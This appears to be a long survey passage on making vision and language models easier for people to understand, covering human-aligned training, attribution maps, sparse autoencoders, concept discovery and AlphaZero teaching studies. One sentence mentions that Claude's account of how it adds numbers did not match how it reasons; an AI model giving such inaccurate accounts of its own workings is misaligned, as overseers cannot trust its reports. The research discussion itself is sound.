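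Locality also predicted the description scores, which suggests that the click test is not the full explanation. But the people who wrote the descriptions also learned about each feature from heat maps, and a map with one bright spot is easier to interpret than a diffuse one. CLIP then compared their descriptions with small crops around the brightest spot. The model ranking was much the same when CLIP used whole photographs, so the crops probably matter less than the maps.

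In the older test, people chose between pictures and did not have to locate anything. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's response was and how well people understood it. They compared individual units rather than the averages of different models, and the problem of elimination affects their scores too. Still, their result is a reason to suspect that locality helps people find a feature more than it helps them understand it.

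### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A researcher could make several copies of DINOv2 and give each the same amount of further training on the same pictures, but with a different goal.

| Goal of the further training | What an improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Match people's answers in NIGHTS | The original result is repeatable |
| Match the same answers after shuffling them | Further training is enough, whatever people said |
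| Make features more local, without human answers | Locality is enough |
| Match people's answers while locality stays at its original level | Fine similarity to people helps in its own right |
| Match people's coarse judgments while locality stays at its original level | Human-like broad categories help in their own right |

Comparing the third and fourth copies would be the most informative. If only the local copy improved, agreement with people would be useful only as one way to produce local features, and developers could get the same benefit without collecting human judgments. If the copy that matched people improved while its locality stayed the same, locality could not explain the gain.

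The researcher would need several copies for each goal, because a single copy might do well by luck, and would have to compare copies of similar accuracy in case the gain came from a loss of ability. People would also need to take a test in which location doesn't matter, such as picking out the one photograph in five that doesn't activate a feature. If a copy improved only on the click test, its features would be easier to find but not necessarily easier to understand.

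### Evidence from other ways of finding and scoring features

No independent group appears to have repeated either click study, but a much larger comparison bears on the same question. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied 162 models without using sparse autoencoders. For each model, they calculated the similarity between every pair of 22,248 photographs and broke the resulting table S down into 50 dimensions:

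S ≈ W Wᵀ

Each column of W is one dimension and contains a non-negative score for how strongly each photograph belongs to it. Mahner and colleagues then measured how often each dimension reappeared in other models, and showed people the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions.

People could see no common object, concept or appearance in 78 per cent of the dimensions most specific to one model, compared with only 4 per cent of the most widely shared dimensions. Models with more widely shared dimensions were also better at predicting people's odd-one-out choices, with a correlation of 0.76. After further training on human similarity judgments, eight of the nine models examined had more widely shared dimensions than before.

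This fits the idea that human-like models have clearer features, and a result from 162 models is far more convincing than one from six. But the evidence is indirect, because people labelled dimensions from the original models, not the ones trained further, so nobody has checked whether the further training made the dimensions clearer. Recognising what 64 photographs have in common is also easier than predicting how a model will respond to a new one.

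The dimensions that people could not interpret also mattered. Mahner and colleagues found that dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its similarities as widely shared ones did. Someone who looked only at the clear dimensions would miss much of how the model groups things.

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers want to score features automatically. Chiaburu and colleagues devised a method for doing this with pictures. A program writes captions for small sections of each picture, and a language model uses them to guess what a feature responds to. The language model then predicts the feature's response to other sections. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual responses. An existing measure, the monosemanticity score, instead reflects the similarity among the pictures that activate a feature.

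Using standard sparse autoencoders on a subset of ImageNet, the two methods put three models in opposite orders.

| Model | Score from the language model's predictions | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.355 | 0.003 |
| DINOv2 | 0.280 | 0.006 |
| ViT | 0.211 | 0.081 |

The order also reversed on two other collections of pictures. With another type of autoencoder, ViT's score from the language model's predictions rose to 0.422, almost level with DINOv2's. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* used only one type, so its ranking might also change with another. It did find that the autoencoder's random start made little difference, since keeping only the features that appeared in two training runs with different starts changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points.

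In a small survey covering only two features, the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's scores. The comparison used just 14 pictures, and the uncertainty range for the correlation was 0.13 to 0.87. For now, a human-like model ranking first on an automatic score is weak evidence that people would understand its features best.

People can also find a feature clear without the model using it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose features or activation patterns were partly fixed at random. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. The click studies reduce this problem by choosing features that matter to a classifier's decisions, but neither reports how well people do with features from a randomised autoencoder. Testing this would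 show how much of a high score comes from the model and how much from how researchers select and display examples.

### Comparable tests on language models

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested features from a small language model, SmolLM2, by showing judges five short pieces of text, four of which activated a feature and one of which did not. The judges tried to pick out the intruder. They didn't have to describe the feature, which matters because people may recognise a pattern that they can't easily put into words.

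Across 56 features, people found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on about one in seven. As with pictures, strong responses were the easiest to understand, with accuracy rising to 78 per cent for the strongest. The judges were the researchers, so people who know less about such features might do worse.

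Claude 3.5 Sonnet also took the test, and its scores for the 56 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's. It usually scored lower than people, so there was no sign that it was relying on patterns people could not see. These results make the intruder test more promising for automatic scoring than the picture methods.

With an automatic judge, researchers could compare many language models, including versions of the same model with more and less human-like representations. Paulo and Belrose tested only one model, and no published study seems to have made that comparison. The evidence that human-like models have clearer features therefore comes entirely from vision.

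## Can training make a model reason more like a person?

If people understand human-like models better, developers need a way to produce such models without losing accuracy. Equally accurate models can use very different evidence, so rewarding correct answers is not enough. Researchers have therefore tried training networks on people's importance maps and similarity judgments, limiting how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes, and building models from the rules people use to make decisions.

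### Training on the parts that matter

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained networks on both the correct answers and annotations showing which parts of the input should not affect them. They were motivated partly by a hospital model that had learned to treat asthma as a good sign in pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma were at greater risk, but those in the model's data had done well because hospitals gave them better care. A hospital using the model to prioritize patients would have ranked those with asthma lower.

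Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. Ross and colleagues gave it three parts:

loss = wrong answers + λ₁ × Σ (A × gradient)² + λ₂ × Σ (weights)²

A is 1 for parts of the input that someone has marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. If someone marks the meadow in a photograph of a cow, training penalizes the network whenever a small change to the meadow would change its output. The last term discourages large weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. Ross and colleagues did not require large gradients on the relevant parts, because a network that classifies a cow confidently may hardly respond to a small change in the cow.

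Researchers first tested this kind of training on 25-pixel pictures that either of two rules could sort perfectly. In one category, the four corners were the same colour and three pixels at the top were all different colours, while pictures in the other category had neither property. Without guidance, the network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked pictures, or 50 if every training batch included some of them.

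In another test, the shade of a grey square in the corner of each training picture revealed which handwritten digit the picture showed. An ordinary network was right on 99.6 per cent of the training pictures but only 55 per cent of new ones in which the shade was random. Penalising the network's gradients in the squares during training solved the problem.

This method requires someone to know about the shortcut. When nobody does, Ross and colleagues suggest training one network, marking as irrelevant whatever it relied on most, training another, and repeating until accuracy falls. An expert can then choose among accurate models that use different rules. On the 25-pixel pictures, this procedure found both rules and no others.

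### The neural harmonizer

The *neural harmonizer*, which Fel and colleagues developed after finding that accurate networks agreed poorly with ClickMe maps, trains a network to match people's maps. Its loss is

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖ + classification loss + λ₂ Σ θ²

- g is the network's gradient map and φ is the human importance map.
- Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to size i. Comparing the maps at several sizes gives the network some credit for highlighting a spot close to the right one.
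- z standardises a map by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out its values are.
- The ⁺ sign replaces negative values with zero, so only parts of above-average importance count.
- The classification loss penalises wrong labels, and the last term discourages large weights, θ.

Suppose a picture has four pixels, and only one size of map is in use.

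| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Original map | 4, 2, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 1 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Standardised map | 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 | −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0 |
| Negative values removed | 1.41, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1.41, 0 |

The distance between the final maps is √(1.41² + 1.41²), or 2. Doubling every value in either original map would not change this distance. Without standardising, a network could sometimes reduce the penalty by making its gradients larger or smaller while still highlighting the wrong places.

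Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. The alignment of ViT, a vision transformer, rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4 per cent. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly, while EfficientNetB0 became much better aligned but hardly more accurate. Networks therefore don't have to become less aligned as they become more accurate. Training took about a day on eight cores of Google's specialised chips, so most of the effort goes into collecting the human maps. Fel and colleagues suspect that a model as large as CLIP might need more maps than ClickMe has.

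The rise in alignment is weak evidence by itself, because the score compares the same gradient maps that the loss trains. A better test, which involved no gradients, had people and networks look for animals in partly hidden photographs. The harmonized ViT used the visible pixels in a much more human-like way, although nothing in its training directly required this. This suggests the network had learned to base its decisions on the pixels people had marked as important.

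The reason accuracy improved is less clear. When Fel and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet50 with the same settings but without the maps, the networks reached only their usual accuracy. They report no such check for the ViT, which gained the most from harmonizing. Their main results also don't include a network trained on random or irrelevant maps, so the gain might not depend on what the maps highlight.

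### Do the maps have to be right?

This possibility is serious because *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) found exactly this in models that answer questions about pictures. Such models often guess from the question alone. If most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" without using the picture. The researchers used a test in which the common answers differ from those in training, so guessing usually fails.

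Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 percentage points, apparently by making models rely on the right regions. HINT used maps of human attention, and SCR used people's written explanations. Shrestha and colleagues repeated both kinds of training with the wrong regions. They made the irrelevant maps by reversing the importance scores, so that the least important regions became the most important.

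| Regions used in training | Accuracy with HINT | Accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Those people indicated | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing during training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The extra training apparently helped by disrupting the model's tendency to guess common answers. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0 per cent to 73.9 with HINT and 75.9 with SCR. On another test, where guessing still worked because the common answers stayed the same, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the maps with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. Applying it to 1 per cent of the training data was enough to reach 48.9 per cent accuracy.

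Training on the correct regions did have some effect. It made the region that most influenced a correct answer more likely to be one of the three most relevant, compared with the other models. But this happened for only about 30 per cent of HINT's correct answers and 20 per cent of SCR's.

Ying and colleagues later obtained a gain that did depend on the maps. Their method, VISFIS, adds four aims to ordinary training:

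1. The model should answer correctly when it sees only the relevant objects.
2. It should be unsure when it sees only irrelevant ones.
3. Its explanation should give irrelevant objects scores near zero.
4. Its explanation should match the map of what is relevant.

They tested VISFIS on three collections of questions, again changing which answers were common.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
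|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| VISFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VISFIS with random maps | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Training with random maps gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, so disruption alone cannot explain the gain. VISFIS also improved accuracy when the common answers stayed the same, which HINT and SCR had not done in the earlier study. On CLEVR-XAI, each aim alone added between 1.5 and 4.8 points, and together they added 7.0.

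These gains required maps that correctly marked what mattered in the picture, but the maps didn't have to come from people. The maps for CLEVR-XAI came from its computer-generated scenes, and those for GQA came from detailed descriptions of the pictures and from the programs that generated the questions. Only VQA-HAT used maps made by people, who uncovered parts of a blurred picture to answer a question, and its gain was the smallest.

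### When only the explanation changes

Ying and colleagues' results also show that an explanation can look more human without a matching change in how the model decides. The table compares models trained with different aims on CLEVR-XAI. Agreement is the correlation between the explanation and the correct map, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Accuracy with relevant objects only | Confidence with irrelevant objects only | Agreement with the correct map |
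|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 48.8% | 55.2% | 28.8 |
| Adding aim 3, low scores for irrelevant objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 28.6 |
| Adding aim 4, matching the map | 61.2% | 64.2% | 37.2 |
| All four aims | 76.7% | 43.6% | 22.7 |

Training the model's explanations to match the map made them agree with it more and made the model better at answering from the relevant objects, but it also made the model more confident when it could see only irrelevant ones. The model trained with all four aims did best on both tests of behaviour, yet its explanations agreed with the map less than the ordinary model's did. Some of its advantage may come from practice, since it alone was trained on pictures with the irrelevant objects hidden and pictures with the relevant ones hidden.

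An explanation based on gradients can mislead because a gradient shows only the effect of a small change. Suppose the grass classifier learns to calculate

score = S(grass) + 0.01 × cow

Here "grass" and "cow" measure how strongly each is present, from 0 to 1. S rises suddenly from 0 to 1 when "grass" reaches 0.5. The classifier outputs "cow" if the score is above 0.5.

When the grass value is 0.9, slightly more or less grass doesn't change the score, so the gradient for grass is zero. The gradient for the cow is only 0.01, but standardising the map removes its scale. The map therefore highlights the cow and satisfies the neural harmonizer. But erasing the cow lowers the score by at most 0.01, while erasing the grass lowers it by 1. The classifier still relies on grass, and the map no longer shows this.

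Nobody has shown that a harmonized network works this way, and the ViT's results in the animal experiment are evidence that it does not. The example does show why researchers have to test the decisions as well as the maps. For the grass classifier, the important tests would be these:

| Test after training | If only the explanation changed | If the evidence changed too |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map for a cow in a meadow | Highlights the cow | Highlights the cow |
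| Output for an empty meadow | "Cow" | Something else |
| Output for a cow on a beach | Something else | "Cow" |

Real photographs are better for these tests than pictures with parts blanked out, because a network may react to the blank patch itself. Researchers should also run the tests before training, to see what training changed, and on a copy of the network trained with wrong maps. A different attribution method from the one used in training can reveal whether a network has only adjusted its gradients. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy on the training data, since a model that had learned to use the right evidence should not do much worse there.

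### Limiting how quickly the output can change

Fel examined a second way to bring models closer to people, which restricts what a network can compute and uses no human maps. A *1-Lipschitz network* is one whose output cannot change faster than its input:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖

The left side is the difference between the outputs for two pictures, and the right side is the distance between the pictures. If a positive output means "cow" and a picture has an output of 3, any change that reverses the answer must be at least 3 in size. Ordinary networks have no such limit, so a change too small to see can reverse their answers. Their gradients often point towards these changes, which is one reason the maps look speckled.

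Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, combined this limit with a loss based on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one collection into another with the least total movement. For two categories, A and B, the loss is

L = average f(B) − average f(A) + λ × average of max(0, m − y·f(x))

The first two terms push the outputs for the categories as far apart as the limit allows. The last term, where y is 1 for category A and −1 for category B, adds a penalty for any picture on the wrong side of the boundary or within a margin m of it.

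Serrurier and colleagues prove that in the ideal solution, the gradient at each picture points along the line to its counterpart in the other category, so following it far enough transforms the picture. In their examples, a handwritten 0 became a 5, and mouths in photographs of faces opened or closed. A gradient map of such a network shows what would have to change in a picture to change the network's answer, which people can understand more easily than speckle. For cats and dogs, the map emphasised the colour of the eyes and the size of the nose. The transformations were less clear on ImageNet, perhaps because it has a thousand categories.

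The constrained networks matched ClickMe maps better than any of the more than 100 other networks compared, including the harmonized ResNet50. But their accuracy on ImageNet was 67 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design. Doubling the number of parameters raised it to 70 per cent. Training took three to six times as long, though the finished network took about as much computation to run.

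These networks may not use more human-like evidence than ordinary ones. Serrurier and colleagues tested how faithful each network's gradient maps were by correlating the importance the maps gave a group of pixels with the fall in the network's output when noise replaced those pixels. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.240 for the constrained network and 0.004 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary network's maps showed almost nothing about what it used. The constrained network may have matched people's maps better partly because its own maps were more accurate.

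The constraint does not favour the evidence a person would use. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the easiest way to turn the cow pictures into camel pictures might be to change the background. The gradient map would then clearly highlight the grass, which would help a person understand the network without making it reason like a person.

### Training on similarity judgments

Other methods change how a model groups things. The NIGHTS collection contains 20,019 sets of three images, according to *DiffSim* (2024). Each set has a reference image and two variations, with human judgments of which variation is more similar to the reference. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned vision models on these judgments to produce DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity.

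*Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes later work by Sundaram and colleagues, in which models trained this way became better at counting objects, finding other pictures of the same object and tracing objects' outlines. However, the copy of DINOv2 whose features were easier to locate after training on NIGHTS lost seven percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet.

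NIGHTS covers fine-grained similarity between pictures. For broader categories, Muttenthaler and colleagues first used the linear transformation described earlier, which also improved agreement with two datasets in which people had arranged pictures by similarity. But fitting a transformation only to human judgments can damage distinctions that other tasks need. Their next method, gLocal, therefore brings the model's broad categories closer to people's while keeping each picture's nearest neighbours mostly unchanged. It preserved or slightly improved performance on other tasks.

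Human judgments are expensive to collect, so the 2025 *Nature* paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues uses them to train a model that can produce more. The method, AligNet, has four steps:

1. The researchers transform the representations of a large vision model to match people's choices on THINGS, and how uncertain people are about them. This model becomes the teacher.
2. They use the teacher to sort ImageNet pictures into clusters, then draw sets of three, usually with two related pictures and one less related.
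3. The teacher gives a probability that each pair is the most similar.
4. A second model, the student, adjusts its representations until its probabilities are close to the teacher's.

In the earlier odd-one-out example, the model rated a buffalo as slightly more similar to grass than to a spider. If a teacher model gave the buffalo-spider pair a probability of 0.7, training would move the student model's representation of the buffalo closer to the spider and away from the grass. The student would also copy the teacher's mistakes. The teacher matched people's choices on 61.7 per cent of the THINGS triplets, against a ceiling of 66.67 per cent.

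AligNet improved agreement with people most on coarse judgments, where it had been weakest.

| Level of judgment | Before AligNet | After AligNet |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% |

The best models had little room to improve at class boundaries. The paper gives ViT-L's score as 93.67 per cent before training and 93.24 after, but also calls this a relative improvement of 0.62 per cent, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The models' uncertainty also became more human-like. On coarse judgments, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

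The researchers also tested whether the models could learn new categories from one labelled picture each. Performance improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising pet breeds. All the models also improved on test pictures from different subgroups than the training pictures, and on natural photographs chosen because they fool networks. The largest gain on those photographs was 9.5 percentage points.

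The new groupings were recognisably human. In a further study, every participant agreed more often with an AligNet model than with a model without this alignment when the two disagreed. These experiments measured how well the models matched people and performed tasks, but not whether people could predict the models better. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports that coarse agreement in particular goes with more readable features, so AligNet models are good candidates for testing whether people can predict an aligned model better.

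Models may be able to reach this kind of agreement without training on human similarity judgments. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes networks trained to sort ImageNet images into only 2 to 64 broad classes. The classes came from the representations of existing networks or from the pixels. The coarsely trained networks agreed with people's similarity judgments better than any others in the comparison. Training on human judgments may therefore help partly by making a model attend to broad distinctions, which developers could encourage without collecting those judgments.

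### Vision-language and language models

Researchers have applied similar methods to models that connect pictures with text, mostly versions of CLIP. *Beginning with You* (2025) uses people's choices among three images to set a model's starting weights before the usual training on images and captions, and reports better representations and closer alignment. It also describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who fine-tuned CLIP on a 66-number summary of how people judge each object. Their version matched human judgments and brain responses more closely.

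The same paper notes that training CLIP to resist adversarial examples brings its representations closer to human judgments without human labels. Adversarial training also made metamers easier for people to recognise, and 1-Lipschitz networks, which resist small input changes by design, agreed best with ClickMe maps. Preventing a model from relying on details that people cannot see apparently removes some of the differences between models and people, but it doesn't determine which visible details the model will use.

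There is less evidence about large language models. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that they have a similar weakness with broad categories, because predicting the next word mainly requires telling likely words apart. Training on behaviour alone has limits. Centaur, the model trained on human choices, learned to predict them without acquiring people's memory constraints. Training a language model on people's written explanations might make its explanations more human without changing how it reasons, as with Claude's account of how it adds numbers.

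### Building a model from people's decision rules

A developer can start with a model that can follow only human-like rules, instead of changing an existing network. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews about such decisions, one person objected that AI systems "don't think like a human".

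The interviews also showed that people simplify. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and some just counted the considerations in each patient's favour. Cousins and colleagues therefore model a choice in two stages. The first converts each fact about a patient into a contribution, and the second adds up the contributions and compares the patients:

P(choose A) = σ( Σᵢ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)] )

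Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the values of one fact, such as the number of dependents, for patients A and B. The rule hᵢ converts each value into a contribution, and σ turns the total difference into a probability. The model learns a separate set of rules from each person's choices. In a more flexible version, the rule for one fact can depend on another fact.

Cousins and colleagues derive this form from assumptions about how a person chooses. The order of the patients should not matter. The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C should determine the probability of choosing A over C. The effect of changing two facts about a patient should follow from the effects of changing each one. A further technical condition requires every degree of preference to be possible.

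One of the simulated decision-makers gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. Suppose patient A would gain ten years, has three dependents and has waited two years, while patient B would gain eight years, has one dependent and has waited seven years. Each scores two points, so the decision-maker chooses between them at random. A model that gave equal weight to every additional dependent would wrongly favour A for having three.

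The researchers tested the method on the simulated decision-makers and on real choices by 15 people in one study and 40 in another. The table compares its average accuracy with that of some standard methods.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression, which weights and adds the facts | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
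| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

Building human-like rules into the two-stage model did not reduce its accuracy, but on the real choices it was hardly more accurate than logistic regression. Its main advantage is that people can read the rules it learns. In the rules it learned for one participant, the numbers of dependents and alcoholic drinks mattered most, and past crimes hardly mattered. The first dependent counted much more than the second, and the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression showed only which facts mattered most and least. The two-stage model predicted this participant's choices correctly 78 per cent of the time and logistic regression 76 per cent, a difference too small to show which model described the decisions correctly.

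The simulated choices provide better evidence because the researchers knew the rules behind them. The model recovered the thresholds for having any dependents and for waiting more than six years. But it cannot fully represent the rule that gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life. The simulated decision-maker gives a one-point advantage to a gain of 10 years over 5, 15 over 10, and 15 over 5. If the first two advantages are one point each, the model's formula makes the third two points.

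Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions describe an ideal process and that real people are less consistent, sometimes preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They leave open whether an AI system should follow the process people use or the one people would prefer to use. They have not yet tested whether the people whose choices they modelled recognise the rules as their own, or whether other people can use those rules to predict what the model will do.

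The approach depends on a short list of facts that people already understand. A photograph doesn't come with such a list, so a developer would first need a network to identify the cow, the grass and anything else that matters, and that network could still do so in ways that no person would.

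## Can people learn to understand a model that reasons differently?

Developers can also leave a model as it is and change what people see or learn. This works on models already in use and doesn't reduce their accuracy. It also fits Fel's second hypothesis, that heat maps failed because they show where a model's evidence is but not what that evidence is.

### Showing what the model found

A *concept-based explanation* describes a model's decisions in terms of recurring patterns in its activity, such as one that responds to grass, and shows people examples of each pattern. In an early version, researchers had to choose the concepts and collect pictures of them in advance, so they could test only for concepts they had already thought of. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, introduced a method of the same name that finds concepts automatically. To explain why the grass classifier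 outputs "cow", a researcher would take four steps:

1. Collect pictures that the classifier labels "cow", including any it gets wrong, and cut smaller crops from them.
2. Record the network's representation of each crop, and break these representations down into a few recurring patterns.
3. Measure how much each pattern affects the output.
4. Show people the crops that contain most of each pattern and, for any single picture, a separate heat map for each pattern.

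The second step splits a table of representations, A, into two smaller tables:

A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each row of A represents one crop, each column of W is a concept, and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop. U and W contain no negative numbers, so concepts combine only by adding. A crop of a leg in a meadow might be 0.8 of a grass pattern plus 0.3 of a leg pattern. If a concept seems to mix several things, the researcher can take the 10 per cent of crops that contain the most of it and repeat the process at an earlier stage of the network.

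For the third step, CRAFT randomly weakens all the concepts by different amounts and records how the output varies:

importance of a concept = average variance when only that concept changes / total variance

Suppose the classifier's score is 3 × grass + 1 × cow. Variance grows with the square of each weight, so grass has an importance of 0.9 and cow has 0.1. CRAFT can weaken a concept all the way to zero, so it could also detect the reliance on grass that a gradient missed in the earlier example with a sudden threshold.

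In one of the paper's examples, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heat map did not explain the mistake. CRAFT identified two concepts behind it: dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow.

Fel, Picard and colleagues then ran the three tests that Colin and colleagues had used for attribution maps. In these tests, people study some of a model's decisions and predict others. A Utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

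| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method in each test | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CRAFT's concepts without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT's concepts with heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the second round of the husky test, people who had studied CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted 97.3 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 66.2 per cent for people without explanations. But heat maps already worked best in this test. In the leaf test, CRAFT was hardly better than the best heat maps, and in the fox test, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation. By the last round of the fox test, people using CRAFT were right 49.4 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

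The fox result fits poorly with the second hypothesis. Heat maps had highlighted similar regions on both kinds of fox, so knowing what the model found in those regions should have helped most in this case. CRAFT may have failed to isolate whatever the network used to tell the foxes apart. Or it may have isolated it in crops where people could not see it, which would make the first hypothesis plausible again, that the network's strategy is too different from a person's.

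People could at least see that most of CRAFT's concepts were coherent. In a separate test, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other volunteers tried to pick out which of five crops came from a different concept. The experts were right 70 per cent of the time and the others 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. After CRAFT had split the concepts into narrower ones, the scores rose to 75 and 67 per cent, though only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant. A concept can be coherent without the model relying on it, which is why the importance scores matter.

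### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People who look at CRAFT's crops usually already have a concept of dirt or trousers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people could learn concepts that no person had. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game.

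The unfamiliar concepts may lie deeper in such networks. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. Schut and colleagues searched two of AlphaZero's late layers, where AlphaZero's own games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games.

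Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a pattern of activity that was stronger throughout the preferred one:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

Here v is the concept, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are AlphaZero's representations of the positions after t moves of the preferred and rejected continuations. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, and keeping it small makes the concept depend on as few parts of the network as possible. The search has to exclude an all-zero v, which would satisfy the condition without meaning anything. If AlphaZero chose a plan to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

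Each candidate then had to pass two filters. The first tested whether the concept could be taught. A second AI system that did not know the concept studied positions that illustrated it, and the researchers kept the concept only if this helped the system play similar positions. The second filter tested for novelty, keeping only concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the first filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates and the second removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 in every 1,000.

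In one position that illustrates a surviving concept, White's queen and rooks are close to an exposed black king, and most players would press the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

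Four grandmasters, all winners of some kind of world championship, took part in the teaching experiment. They solved a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's moves, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the test also measured how well the grandmasters could predict the program. The 2023 paper gives the scores as percentages, from which readers can work out the number of puzzles.

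| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gain this large, but the study reports no control group, so the grandmasters may have learned only that the natural move was usually wrong, rather than the concepts themselves. That lesson would help with any collection of AlphaZero's surprising moves. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions. The researchers made a similar check with the AI student, which did not improve when they taught it from random patterns. The 2025 paper says only that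 the results "suggest" an improvement.

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, most people who need to understand a model are not among the world's best at its task. Schut and colleagues chose champions because the concepts might lie just beyond what these players already knew, which is where the psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought teaching works best. A club player might have learned nothing from the same examples.

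### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for the concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people will generally need new words. When researchers at OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether text was positive or negative, they called it a "sentiment neuron". An invented word would have reminded people that the unit might respond to something other than what they mean by sentiment. A good new word is also general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, and people can combine it with existing words.

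Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. They adjusted only the numbers that encode each new word, until prompts containing the word produced the responses they wanted. The model therefore behaved exactly as before on prompts without the new words.

One of the new words stood for variety. When asked to guess a randomly picked number from 1 to 9, Gemma usually chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and were far more likely to include it.

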